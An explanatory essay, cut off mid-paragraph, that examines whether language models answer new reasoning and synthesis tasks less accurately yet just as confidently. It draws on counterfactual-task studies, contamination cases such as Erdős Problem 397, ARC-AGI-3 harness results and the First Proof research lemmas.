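# Confident errors of language models on new reasoning and synthesis tasks, and what they mean for claims of reliability

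## The claim, and what makes a task new to a model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models, and people use them to answer questions, write code, summarise documents and, increasingly, attempt unsolved problems in mathematics. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one. A common account is that language models reproduce widespread internet content well but do badly on tasks that require new reasoning or synthesis (combining known facts or methods into a result that nobody has written down yet). According to this account, their answers sound equally confident in both cases, so a user can infer little about a model's reliability on new questions from a good record on ordinary ones.

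That account combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Testing them also requires first deciding what would make a task new to a model whose training text covers a large part of the public internet.

### How developers train a language model

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

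The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web. At each position they compute a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the penalty. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. The model learns to put a high probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is" because many pages continue that way. For a sentence that no page contains, the probability depends on patterns the model learned from other sentences, which may not fit.

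After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In one method, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the first towards answers that the second scores highly. Another method uses tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems with a known final answer or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model generates many attempts, the software checks them, and developers adjust the model towards the attempts that passed. A given question may therefore have appeared in the model's training data as web text, in a rated conversation or as a practice problem, and outsiders usually cannot inspect any of these sources.

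### The four premises

Laid out in order, the common account has four premises, though the last is really a conclusion from the others:

1. Accuracy is high on common content, meaning questions whose answers appear often in the training text.
2. Accuracy falls on new tasks.
3. Confidence does not fall with it.
4. Therefore general reliability claims, which state that users can depend on a system for some range of tasks, do not extend to new work.

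The claim depends heavily on the third premise. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 95% of common questions right and 60% of new ones. If it assigns its answers probabilities of 95% and 60% respectively, its confidence matches its accuracy, which statisticians call calibration, and a user who reads the probabilities knows when to check. If it assigns 95% to the new answers as well, it is overconfident about them by 35 percentage points, and the user gets no warning. The second premise alone would support a much weaker conclusion, that new work needs a model that signals when its answers are uncertain.

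The account draws on two lines of criticism, both of which people now describe slightly inaccurately. The older comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that languages pair forms with meanings, while a language model's training data contain only forms. They therefore described the model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities of how these combine and without reference to meaning. They called it a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning governed by chance. Readers miss this, they argued, because people interpret any fluent text by imagining someone who meant something by it, and so supply part of the coherence they find in machine text.

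This thesis is about meaning and readers, and does not by itself predict which questions a model will get wrong. A system without access to meaning might still answer new questions correctly wherever the patterns of form are enough. A correct machine proof of a previously unproved theorem therefore would not refute the thesis, nor does the thesis prove the second premise. Bender and colleagues described a reader's impression and did not measure confidence, so their account is close to the third premise but not the same.

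François Chollet, a computer scientist, made a claim that does predict errors. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, a post of December 2024, he described a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human text. Given a prompt, the model fetches the program that the prompt maps to and runs it on the input. On Chollet's view, this "memorize, fetch, apply" scheme can reach any level of skill at any task with suitable training data, but it cannot adapt to a task for which the store holds no program. A model can therefore be highly skilled yet unable to adapt, and a test that draws on familiar material will detect only the skill.

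That post was about an exception, OpenAI's o3, which had just scored 75.7% on Chollet's own test of adaptation. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as crediting o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". Chollet attributed this ability to o3 writing out lines of reasoning and searching among them before it answers, which lets it recombine its stored knowledge on the spot. On that account, the criticism applied to models that answer in a single pass. Most leading systems since o3 also reason at length before answering, so anyone who cites Chollet for the second premise today has to show that the errors persist in the kind of system he exempted.

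### Four kinds of novelty

A task is new to a model, as the term is used here, if either the answer or the rule for finding it was missing from the model's training. At least four kinds of task fit this definition.

The mildest way a task can be new to a model is in its wording. For example, a tester might take a textbook problem about when two trains will meet, replace the trains with barges on a canal, and change the distances. The new problem's exact wording doesn't appear in any text, but the method for solving it is the one in the textbook.

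A task can also be new because it combines known parts in a way the model has not seen. One example is asking how many days passed between the signing of the Treaty of Tordesillas and the death of Johannes Kepler. Both dates are in many reference works, but the number of days between them is probably in none, so a model has to retrieve the dates and calculate the difference.

Changing a problem's rule, by contrast, can make the familiar answer wrong. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. If the host instead chooses at random between the other two doors and happens to reveal no prize, switching wins only half the time, although the two problems share nearly all their words. Chollet's ARC puzzles are the extreme case, because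 the solver has no old rule to fall back on. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* describes each puzzle as a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

Last, there are questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the unsolved ones that looked hardest and most interesting, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

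Of these, the unseen combination is synthesis by definition. Rewording a task does not make it synthesis, and neither does changing a rule by itself, since the solver has to follow one instruction rather than join several pieces. Many unanswered questions can be solved by combining published methods once somebody tries it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Erdős Problem 728 as an open but minor problem that was solved with known techniques. Other unanswered questions need an idea that the literature does not contain. A 60-year-old Erdős problem that an amateur gave to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt may be one of them. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reported that the model's solution seems to use a method entirely new to problems of its type. The line between the two kinds of question is blurry, because new methods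 also build on earlier ones.

Evidence about one kind of new task does not necessarily apply to another. A model that can still solve a word problem when barges replace trains may nevertheless give the old answer to the altered Monty Hall problem. A model that settles an open question in combinatorics may have done so by recombining known ideas, which would be weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar rules.

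### How testers secure novelty, and how it leaks away

The main threat to any such test is contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers appear in the model's training data. Testers have several ways to guard against it.

One way to find tasks that are new to a model is to use questions that first appeared after its training cut-off, the date when developers stopped collecting training text. These should be new to the model. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier effort of this kind, RealMath, a set of research-level questions drawn from papers posted after the cut-off of the models under test. Its makers plan to refresh it regularly. But a theorem in a paper from this year may restate a remark from 1981. The cut-off also doesn't ensure that a question is new when the model can search the web during the test, and *First Proof* notes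 how hard it has become to separate the ability to solve a problem from the ability to find its solution.

Another defence is to keep the problems secret. FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred expert-level problems, is private apart from a dozen samples. However, OpenAI paid for the collection and has access to part of its problems and solutions. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders have to take the company's word on whether it did. Testing any commercial model also involves sending the questions to the company that runs it. When Abouzaid and colleagues tested their own problems, they switched off the sharing of data for training, but still allowed for Google keeping the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

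Testers can go further and use questions whose answers have never appeared anywhere, as those eleven mathematicians did with ten problems from their own research. A typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, and each stops being suitable once its answer is published. Someone else may also have published the answer already, so the team kept a question only if a trial run with an AI system did not turn up an earlier solution unknown to them. This is a sensible filter, but the search could miss an existing solution.

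An altered variant of a familiar problem does not have to be kept secret. The tester changes the problem's names, numbers or rules so that a remembered answer no longer fits. Bender and colleagues relied on experiments of this general type, in which careful changes to the test data removed accidental cues that models had exploited. If the change is too small, the remembered method still works and the test covers only wording, but too large a change may make the variant harder than the original or leave it with no answer. Some variants also circulate online. The Monty Hall variant with a careless host has been discussed widely there, so a model that answers "one half" may be recalling that discussion.

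Suppose, though, that a tester could read the whole training set and found the question in it. Even that would not settle whether the model recalled the answer. Tiwari and colleagues explain why with Bayes' rule. Let p be the first part of a passage and s the rest. The probability that a model continues p with s is

P(s | p) = P(p | s) · P(s) / P(p).

The probability a model gives to a sequence s after a beginning p can be high because s belongs specifically to p, which suggests memorisation, or because s is common everywhere. For example, a model may continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" even if it never saw that sentence. The rigorous check is to train the model with and without the passage and compare the results, which requires a separate retraining for every passage. The team did this for 50 passages with a small model. They also used a measure that needs less computation,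 comparing the probability of s after its own beginning with its average probability after randomly chosen beginnings. On the 50 passages, the two measures agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71). For the largest Llama and OPT models they examined, the second measure showed that between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods had counted as memorised were consistent with being common text.

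Testers can seldom prove that a question was absent from a model's training data, and even if it was present, the model may have worked out the answer rather than retrieved it.

### Erdős Problem 397

A case from January 2026 shows most of these difficulties. Let C(m) be the number of ways to choose m things from 2m, so C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. Erdős Problem 397 is the question of whether only finitely many products of such numbers equal another such product, when all the m's in both products are different. Bloom's website listed it as open. On 12 January, Harvey (2026) reported under the headline *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* that Neel Somani had put the question to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and received a solution.

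The answer is no: there are infinitely many. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, print a proof that Aletheia, a research system at Google DeepMind, had produced before Somani's. For every whole number k from 3 upwards,

C(k) · C(2k−2) · C(8k²−8k+2) = C(k−1) · C(2k) · C(8k²−8k+1).

Checking the identity requires only the ratio of neighbouring terms, C(x)/C(x−1) = 2(2x−1)/x, because everything cancels once the values are substituted. With k = 3, the first two factors give 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the left and 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the right. The right-hand product is 3.96 times the left-hand one, and C(50)/C(49) is also 3.96, so the two sides are equal. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397*, an entry in a library of formally stated conjectures, gives an identity from ChatGPT that becomes the same formula when its a is replaced by k−1.

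The question then turned out to be essentially Problem 3 from the first day of the 2012 test that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. One poster on a web forum had called the problem "too easy". Someone had also asked about it earlier on MathOverflow, a site for professional mathematicians, where Elkies gave another construction.

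The correctness of the proof was never in doubt, but its value as evidence of new reasoning changed. There are two possible explanations for why both systems arrived at the same formula. The forum page, or some text derived from it, may have been in the training data of both, or the formula may be the natural one, which a competent solver would reach without help. Feng and colleagues checked the log of Aletheia's reasoning and confirmed that the system had not copied the published solution during the run. They add that such a log would show no trace of leakage from training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". They think such leakage is very likely for another of their problems, number 1089, because the log never mentions the 1981 paper that holds the answer but repeatedly mentions its sequel.

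Problem 397 was one of several such cases. Of the 13 supposedly open problems to which Aletheia gave a correct and relevant answer, 8 already had published solutions. The team at one point counted 9 new solutions found without human help, but reduced that to 5 as they searched the literature and consulted outside experts. This search took longer than any other step. "Open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and failed to find one, so a problem listed as open may already have been solved.

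### New is not the same as hard

A problem may stay open for decades because nobody has tried to solve it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarised comments by Tao, a mathematician who keeps a public record of AI work on the Erdős problems, in which he warned against assuming that a long-open problem is hard. The problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and many of the easier ones never received serious study. Feng and colleagues also concluded that the problems they studied had stayed open through obscurity.

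A task's novelty depends on how it relates to what the model was trained on, while its difficulty depends on how much correct work it takes. A new task can be easy, such as counting the days between the treaty and Kepler's death. A familiar task can be hard, such as writing out a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof has been in print since 1995, but it runs to more than a hundred pages, and a model could make an error on any of them.

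The distinction between novelty and difficulty matters for the second and third premises because testers who look for new tasks tend to choose hard ones. If accuracy then drops, difficulty alone could explain the drop. Difficulty could also explain overconfidence, which tends to grow on hard questions whether or not they are new, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A fair test needs pairs of tasks that match in difficulty but differ in novelty, such as an original problem and an altered version that people solve equally well when they have seen neither.

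## Accuracy on altered versions of familiar problems

A direct way to test the second premise is to change one condition of a task that models already do well, while keeping the procedure for solving it the same. A model that has learned the procedure should do about equally well on both versions, while a model that has learned the usual answers, or a procedure that works only under the usual conditions, should do worse on the altered one. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) built 11 such pairs and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 on them. It called the familiar version the default and the altered one the counterfactual.

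### Addition in base 9

The simplest pair of tasks is two-digit addition in base 10 and in base 9. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so "10" stands for nine, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. For example, in 27 + 35 the right-hand column adds up to twelve in both bases. In base 10, one writes 2 and carries 1. The left-hand column is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 62. In base 9, twelve is one nine with three left over, so one writes 3, carries 1, and gets 63. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since the sum becomes 25 + 32 = 57, and 57 is 63 in base 9. A solver who slips back into base 10 writes 62, which looks just as plausible.

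Wu and colleagues gave each model 1,000 sums in each of five bases, once with a plain prompt and once with a request to think step by step. With that request, GPT-4 got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. The other three models got at least 82% right in base 10 and less than 10% in base 9.

A model might fail here because it failed to follow the instruction about the base. To check for this, the team also asked which number comes after a given one, an easier question that depends on the same instruction. In base 9, the number after 28 is 30. GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly, so in most cases it had processed the instruction and still got the sum wrong. Claude and PaLM-2 answered only about half correctly, so their low scores on the sums are harder to interpret.

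The other pairs follow the same design. The table gives GPT-4's percentage scores on seven of the eleven tasks when asked to think step by step. The last column shows scores on the comprehension check for the altered version.

| Task | What changed | Default | Altered | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting what a Python program prints | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
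| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Placing objects on a map | Compass directions turned by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Rule for one attribute inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Naming the nth note of a well-known tune | A key other than the usual one | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |

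Half the chess openings were legal, so 53.6% is barely better than guessing. The logic task shows the smallest loss in the table, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this variant allowed a shortcut. If a familiar problem about dogs becomes one about headphones, a model can put "dogs" back, solve the familiar problem and translate the result, but no substitution this simple works for base 9.

The drop was also smaller when the altered condition was more common. GPT-4 got 60.2% of sums right in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but did worse in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but much rarer. On the map task, swapping north and south reduced accuracy far less than rotating all the directions. Wu and colleagues point out that some plotting software has an upside-down vertical axis, so text with that convention probably appeared in training. One would expect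 these patterns if accuracy partly reflects how often a model has seen a condition.

But most scores on the altered versions were above chance, and models that did better on a default task usually did better on its counterfactual too. Wu and colleagues concluded from this that the models both reason and recite, and that ordinary tests still have value.

### Were the variants simply harder?

Wu and colleagues tried to keep each altered task as hard as its original, so that difficulty could not explain the drop in accuracy, but admitted that this was not always possible. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. A solver may also need more steps for the altered task. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes a diagram of base-8 addition in which the solver converts the numbers to base 10, adds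 them, and converts the sum back. This replaces one step with three, and an error can occur at any of them. Musicians often transpose a tune in a similar way, recalling each note in the usual key and then shifting it.

Taking the longer route could itself be a sign that a model has learned only the familiar version, as Wu and colleagues argue about the tunes. Their argument is fair, but it makes the two explanations hard to separate. Testing people on the same tasks would have helped, but the team didn't do so and only conjectured that people given enough time would manage the altered versions.

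In an additional experiment, Wu and colleagues put worked examples into the prompt before asking GPT-4 for a sum. In base 8, one example raised accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%. In base 9, one example raised it from 38.6% to 48.1%, and sixteen raised it to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues stressed that these results still fell short of the 99.9% accuracy in base 10. But the examples removed most of the errors, which would be surprising if the model had lacked the ability to add in other bases. It seems to have had much of the procedure but not to have applied it reliably when the prompt contained only a description. The practical result is the same for most users, because few supply sixteen worked examples, but the cause differs from the one the second premise suggests.

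The dispute over difficulty was sharper for analogies. Two groups of critics, Hodel and West, and Lewis and Mitchell, had tested models on letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. In the ordinary alphabet, a puzzle might show "a b c d" becoming "a b c e" and ask for the same change to "i j k l". The answer is "i j k m", since the last letter moves one place forward. If the alphabet instead begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, the same change turns "x y l k" into "x y l w" and "b f z t" into "b f z n". Models did worse on the shuffled version, and the critics concluded that they had succeeded on ordinary analogies because those resembled the training text.

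Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled version also tests counting. To find which letter comes one or two places after another, a model has to locate both in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. Webb and colleagues therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run small programs. It used them to look up the positions of letters without being told to, and solved the puzzles about as well as human participants. GPT-4 without programs did significantly worse than people. For the version with programs, 46% of errors followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

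This is good evidence that weakness in a side skill can produce a drop that looks like a failure of reasoning. It does not show how much of the drop came from counting, because the two tests differed in other ways. Plain GPT-4 had to give only the answer, while the version with programs could reason at length first. Some of the improvement may have come from that written reasoning. The second test found no significant difference between the model and people, but it used only 120 puzzles instead of 600, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

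On these unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-4 with programs sometimes responded that the pattern was too uncertain instead of giving an answer. The team then had it generate new responses until it gave one, so the accuracy scores don't reflect these expressions of doubt.

### The sisters of Alice's brother

Testers can avoid most of the problem of difficulty by changing only the numbers in a very easy question. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* with what they call the Alice in Wonderland problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the solver must find how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

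The team made four versions with small numbers and gave each to the models at least 30 times with each type of prompt. Most models answered correctly in well under 40% of trials, and several never did. The best three were GPT-4o with 59%, Claude 3 Opus with 51% and GPT-4 with 48%. Accuracy also varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one and almost never on another, though the two differed only in how many brothers and sisters Alice had.

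The team then used control problems to check whether the models lacked some basic skill. These describe the same family and ask a different question:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? The answer is N, and the solver only has to follow the family relations.
- How many siblings does Alice have? The answer is N + M, which also requires addition.
- How many girls are there in total? The answer is M + 1, as in the original problem, and the solver has to notice that Alice is a girl.

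Models that had almost always failed the original problem did well on all three, and the large swings between versions mostly disappeared. So the models could read the numbers, add them and recognise Alice as a girl. Their errors came from combining these steps from the brother's point of view, which is a very small case of synthesis.

The swings between versions, however, are less useful for the second premise than they first appear. All four versions had the same wording, and nothing indicates that the one GPT-4 failed was newer to it than the one it solved. The swings show that a model's success on one problem can be poor evidence of how it will do on a nearly identical one, but they do not show that novelty was the cause.

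Better evidence about novelty comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, a month after Nezhurina and colleagues made the original problem public. It solved nearly all versions of that problem and did equally well when Bob replaced Alice, but its accuracy collapsed on a closely related problem that mentions both Alice and Bob, which the team had not published. The team then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem and found the same pattern, with high accuracy on the original and little improvement on the unpublished problem. This shows that contamination could have produced Claude's results, but not that it did, and a month would have been a short time for a new puzzle to spread and enter the training data.

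In a finding closer to the third premise, the study also reports that wrong answers from models without extended reasoning often came with a persuasive explanation and an assured tone. Nezhurina and colleagues observed this by reading the answers. They did not ask the models for probabilities, so they did not measure calibration. They also counted the answers and found that, on the versions with low accuracy, the most frequent answer was wrong, so asking repeatedly and taking the most frequent answer would not have helped.

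*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) also generates variants from templates, using problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. Nezhurina and colleagues argue that it gives no conclusive evidence of failure in strong models, and that GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B handled its simple variants well. Such routine questions may hide a model's fragility, even when the set is broad. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their own problems are all of one narrow type. Relying on a single awkward question about siblings may exaggerate how fragile a model is.

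Models that reason at length did better on these problems. The team tested several on a version about male and female friends, chosen because earlier versions had been public for longer. DeepSeek-R1 answered 59% correctly and o1-mini 53%, but their accuracy varied widely when only the numbers in the problem changed. The same two models scored 97% and 90% on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems. One smaller model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% over the friends problem and two harder versions, and their accuracy varied much less, although the team couldn't rule out that OpenAI's training data contained similar problems.

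### Unfamiliar rules in 2026

The models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The ARC-AGI tests provide a longer record because ARC Prize, the organisation that runs them, has kept testing new models as they appear. ARC puzzles are also further from familiar problems than the altered variants are, because they have no familiar counterpart.

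The first two versions use the coloured grids described earlier, which were difficult for language models for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models answering without extended reasoning still did poorly on the first version in March 2026, though reasoning models did not. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

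The puzzles may not have been very new to the models by then. The official test puzzles are secret, but developers can automatically generate thousands of similar ones, solve them, check the solutions with software and use them for training. *ARC-AGI-3* expresses the belief that this has happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a reasoning log from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC, yet the log referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the colour code in ARC puzzles. This strongly suggests that the training data included ARC material, but it does not show how much of the score came from that material, because a model that knows the colour code may still have to work out a puzzle's rule.

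ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. A model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It gets no instructions and is not told the goal, so it has to experiment to work out the rules and what counts as winning, then plan its moves. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable objects, and tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the other games in the set. They checked whether one program could solve two of the games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, ARC Prize uses 55 for its own evaluations of models, and 55 are reserved for competitions (*Schema*, 2026).

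The score for each level is based on the number of moves a human player needed, h, and the number the model needed, a, so it isn't the percentage of games solved. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula as (h/a)², with a maximum of 1. A model that completes a level with three times as many moves as the human therefore gets one ninth of the credit, or 11%. The human figure is also a demanding standard because it came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that scores near zero may thus have solved some levels slowly, and its score isn't comparable with the accuracy figures above.

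When ARC-AGI-3 was released, people could solve every game, but no leading model reached 1%. The best score was 0.37% in the first reports and 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, in the paper's April revision. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

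The difference between these two scores comes from the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game, relays its moves and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the effect using GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning between moves and had the model summarise old material when space ran out. These two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

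ARC Prize's second harness for Astra makes the same two changes, which raised the score more than letting the model reason for longer did. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness, compared with 62.7% on the standard one at the highest reasoning setting. Most of what Astra lost on the standard harness therefore seems to have come from forgetting what it had worked out, and little from an inability to work out unfamiliar rules.

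Which score to use depends on the question. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had run on different harnesses. The fair comparison between the models is 62.7% against 7.8%. The second premise concerns whether a system that people can actually use makes more errors when the rules are new. The 99.9% score is more relevant to that, provided the harness contains no help with the games themselves. François Chollet makes a similar distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that are open to every customer and rejects software made for the benchmark. An earlier trial shows the problem with such software. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's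 builders knew and 0% on one they did not.

By this measure, Astra had no general difficulty with unfamiliar rules. With the second harness, at the highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. But the games are a favourable setting in some respects. ARC Prize noted that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, and it declined to call the result proof of general intelligence. A player also learns from every move whether a guess about the rules was right, whereas in the base-9 sums the model had to apply an unfamiliar rule without any feedback before answering.

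The format had also become familiar by September. Developers had been able to study the public games since March and could have trained models on similar ones. That would not break any rules, but the hidden games would then be new only in their details. Results on Witness, an unpublished set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, give some reason to suspect this of Claude Opus 5. The Decoder reported that the model improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't establish what data Anthropic used.

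## Accuracy on research questions with no published answer

The altered sums and the ARC games have answers that their makers wrote down in advance, but synthesis requires the solver to reach a result that it cannot have read anywhere. Research mathematics is a good place to test this because mathematicians prove new results all the time, and their colleagues can check a proof step by step.

### Ten lemmas with encrypted answers

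First Proof, a set of ten problems that Abouzaid and colleagues took from their own research, comes close to a clean test of accuracy on questions with no published answer. Each problem is a lemma, a small theorem that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger one. In problem 4, for example, the solver must decide whether a certain inequality holds for every pair of polynomials with only real roots. The team had proved each lemma in roughly five pages or less and had kept the proofs off the internet and out of talks. They published the questions with encrypted answers on 5 February 2026 and released the answers late on 13 February. In between, anyone could try the problems with any AI system, including one that searches the web.

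Unlike the Erdős problems, these lemmas all had short proofs, and a solver was less likely to find an old, forgotten answer.

Some material had still leaked. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that a proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 already existed. An archived copy of team member Martin Hairer's website also contained a sketch of a proof for problem 1, though the models failed to fill in its gaps. Abouzaid told the magazine that the team had looked for problems that need some originality, not just a mixture of standard techniques. Some failures may therefore reflect a missing idea rather than an inability to combine known ones. The test covers only the last stage of research, since the team had already chosen the questions and the concepts for stating them.

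The team's own trials fit the common account well. According to Scientific American, AI systems produced a confident proof of every lemma, but only the proofs for problems 9 and 10 were correct. Problem 9 was the one with a near-copy in print. "Confident" here describes how the proofs read, not a probability obtained from the models.

### Which answers the developers vouched for

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both entered with stronger systems. OpenAI used an unreleased model that was still in training, and Google used two versions of its research agent Aletheia, A and B, which are built on different Gemini models. The first column of results below gives OpenAI's own assessment a week after the deadline, from *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026). The other two columns give the verdicts of the mathematicians consulted for *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues,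 2026).

| Problem | OpenAI's model | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no claim | no answer | no answer |
| 2 | first thought correct, then wrong | correct | correct |
| 3 | no claim | no answer | no answer |
| 4 | probably correct | no answer | no answer |
| 5 | probably correct | correct | misread the question |
| 6 | probably correct | no answer | no answer |
| 7 | no claim | fatal error | correct |
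| 8 | no claim | inadequate | correct, but disputed |
| 9 | probably correct | correct | correct |
| 10 | probably correct | correct | correct |

OpenAI published a proof attempt for all ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the time that he and his colleagues thought six of them had a high chance of being correct. They gave up on their proof of problem 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis, which left five. The company's early estimate was therefore only slightly too high, but it came from mathematicians who had already received expert feedback, while the model had delivered finished proofs for all ten problems. OpenAI says that its staff also helped to produce the proofs. They sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, asked the model to expand steps that experts had queried, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts.

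Aletheia worked without such help and left four problems unanswered. Some of these cases ended with a report that it had found no solution and others with a timeout, so not every missing answer was an abstention. A final automatic check, set up before the run, also rejected version B's proof of problem 3 as wrong. Feng and colleagues describe this filtering as a central aim of the design. They suspect many researchers would accept fewer solutions in exchange for fewer wrong ones, because expert time for checking is scarce.

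Aletheia's headline result, six problems solved out of ten, counts the better of two versions on each problem, and the team used its own expertise to choose which one to put forward. Version A alone gave six proofs, four of them correct. Version B also gave six, five of them correct if one includes the disputed proof of problem 8. On that count, nine of the twelve proofs were correct, compared with two out of ten in the organisers' trials. Abstaining had a drawback, since OpenAI's model probably solved two of the problems that Aletheia left blank, but it greatly reduced the number of wrong proofs that somebody had to read.

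Mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is correct even when none of them finds an error, as they did on problem 8. Five of seven accepted version B's answer. The other two thought that a step about smoothing the edges of a surface needed more detail before the answer counted as a proof.

### A familiar rule outside its range

Aletheia A gave a polished proof for problem 7, which asks whether a space with certain properties can exist, but the proof failed. It relied on a version of the Euler characteristic. For a surface divided into polygons, this is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. For a cube, it is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

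Some symmetries swap the points of a space in pairs and leave no point where it was. One example swaps each point on the surface of a cube with the point directly opposite. Gluing the partners together leaves 4 corners, 6 edges and 3 faces, and 4 − 6 + 3 = 1, which is half of the cube's original 2. The same halving works for every finite figure with such a symmetry, because each piece of the glued space comes from two pieces of the original, so the original number must be even.

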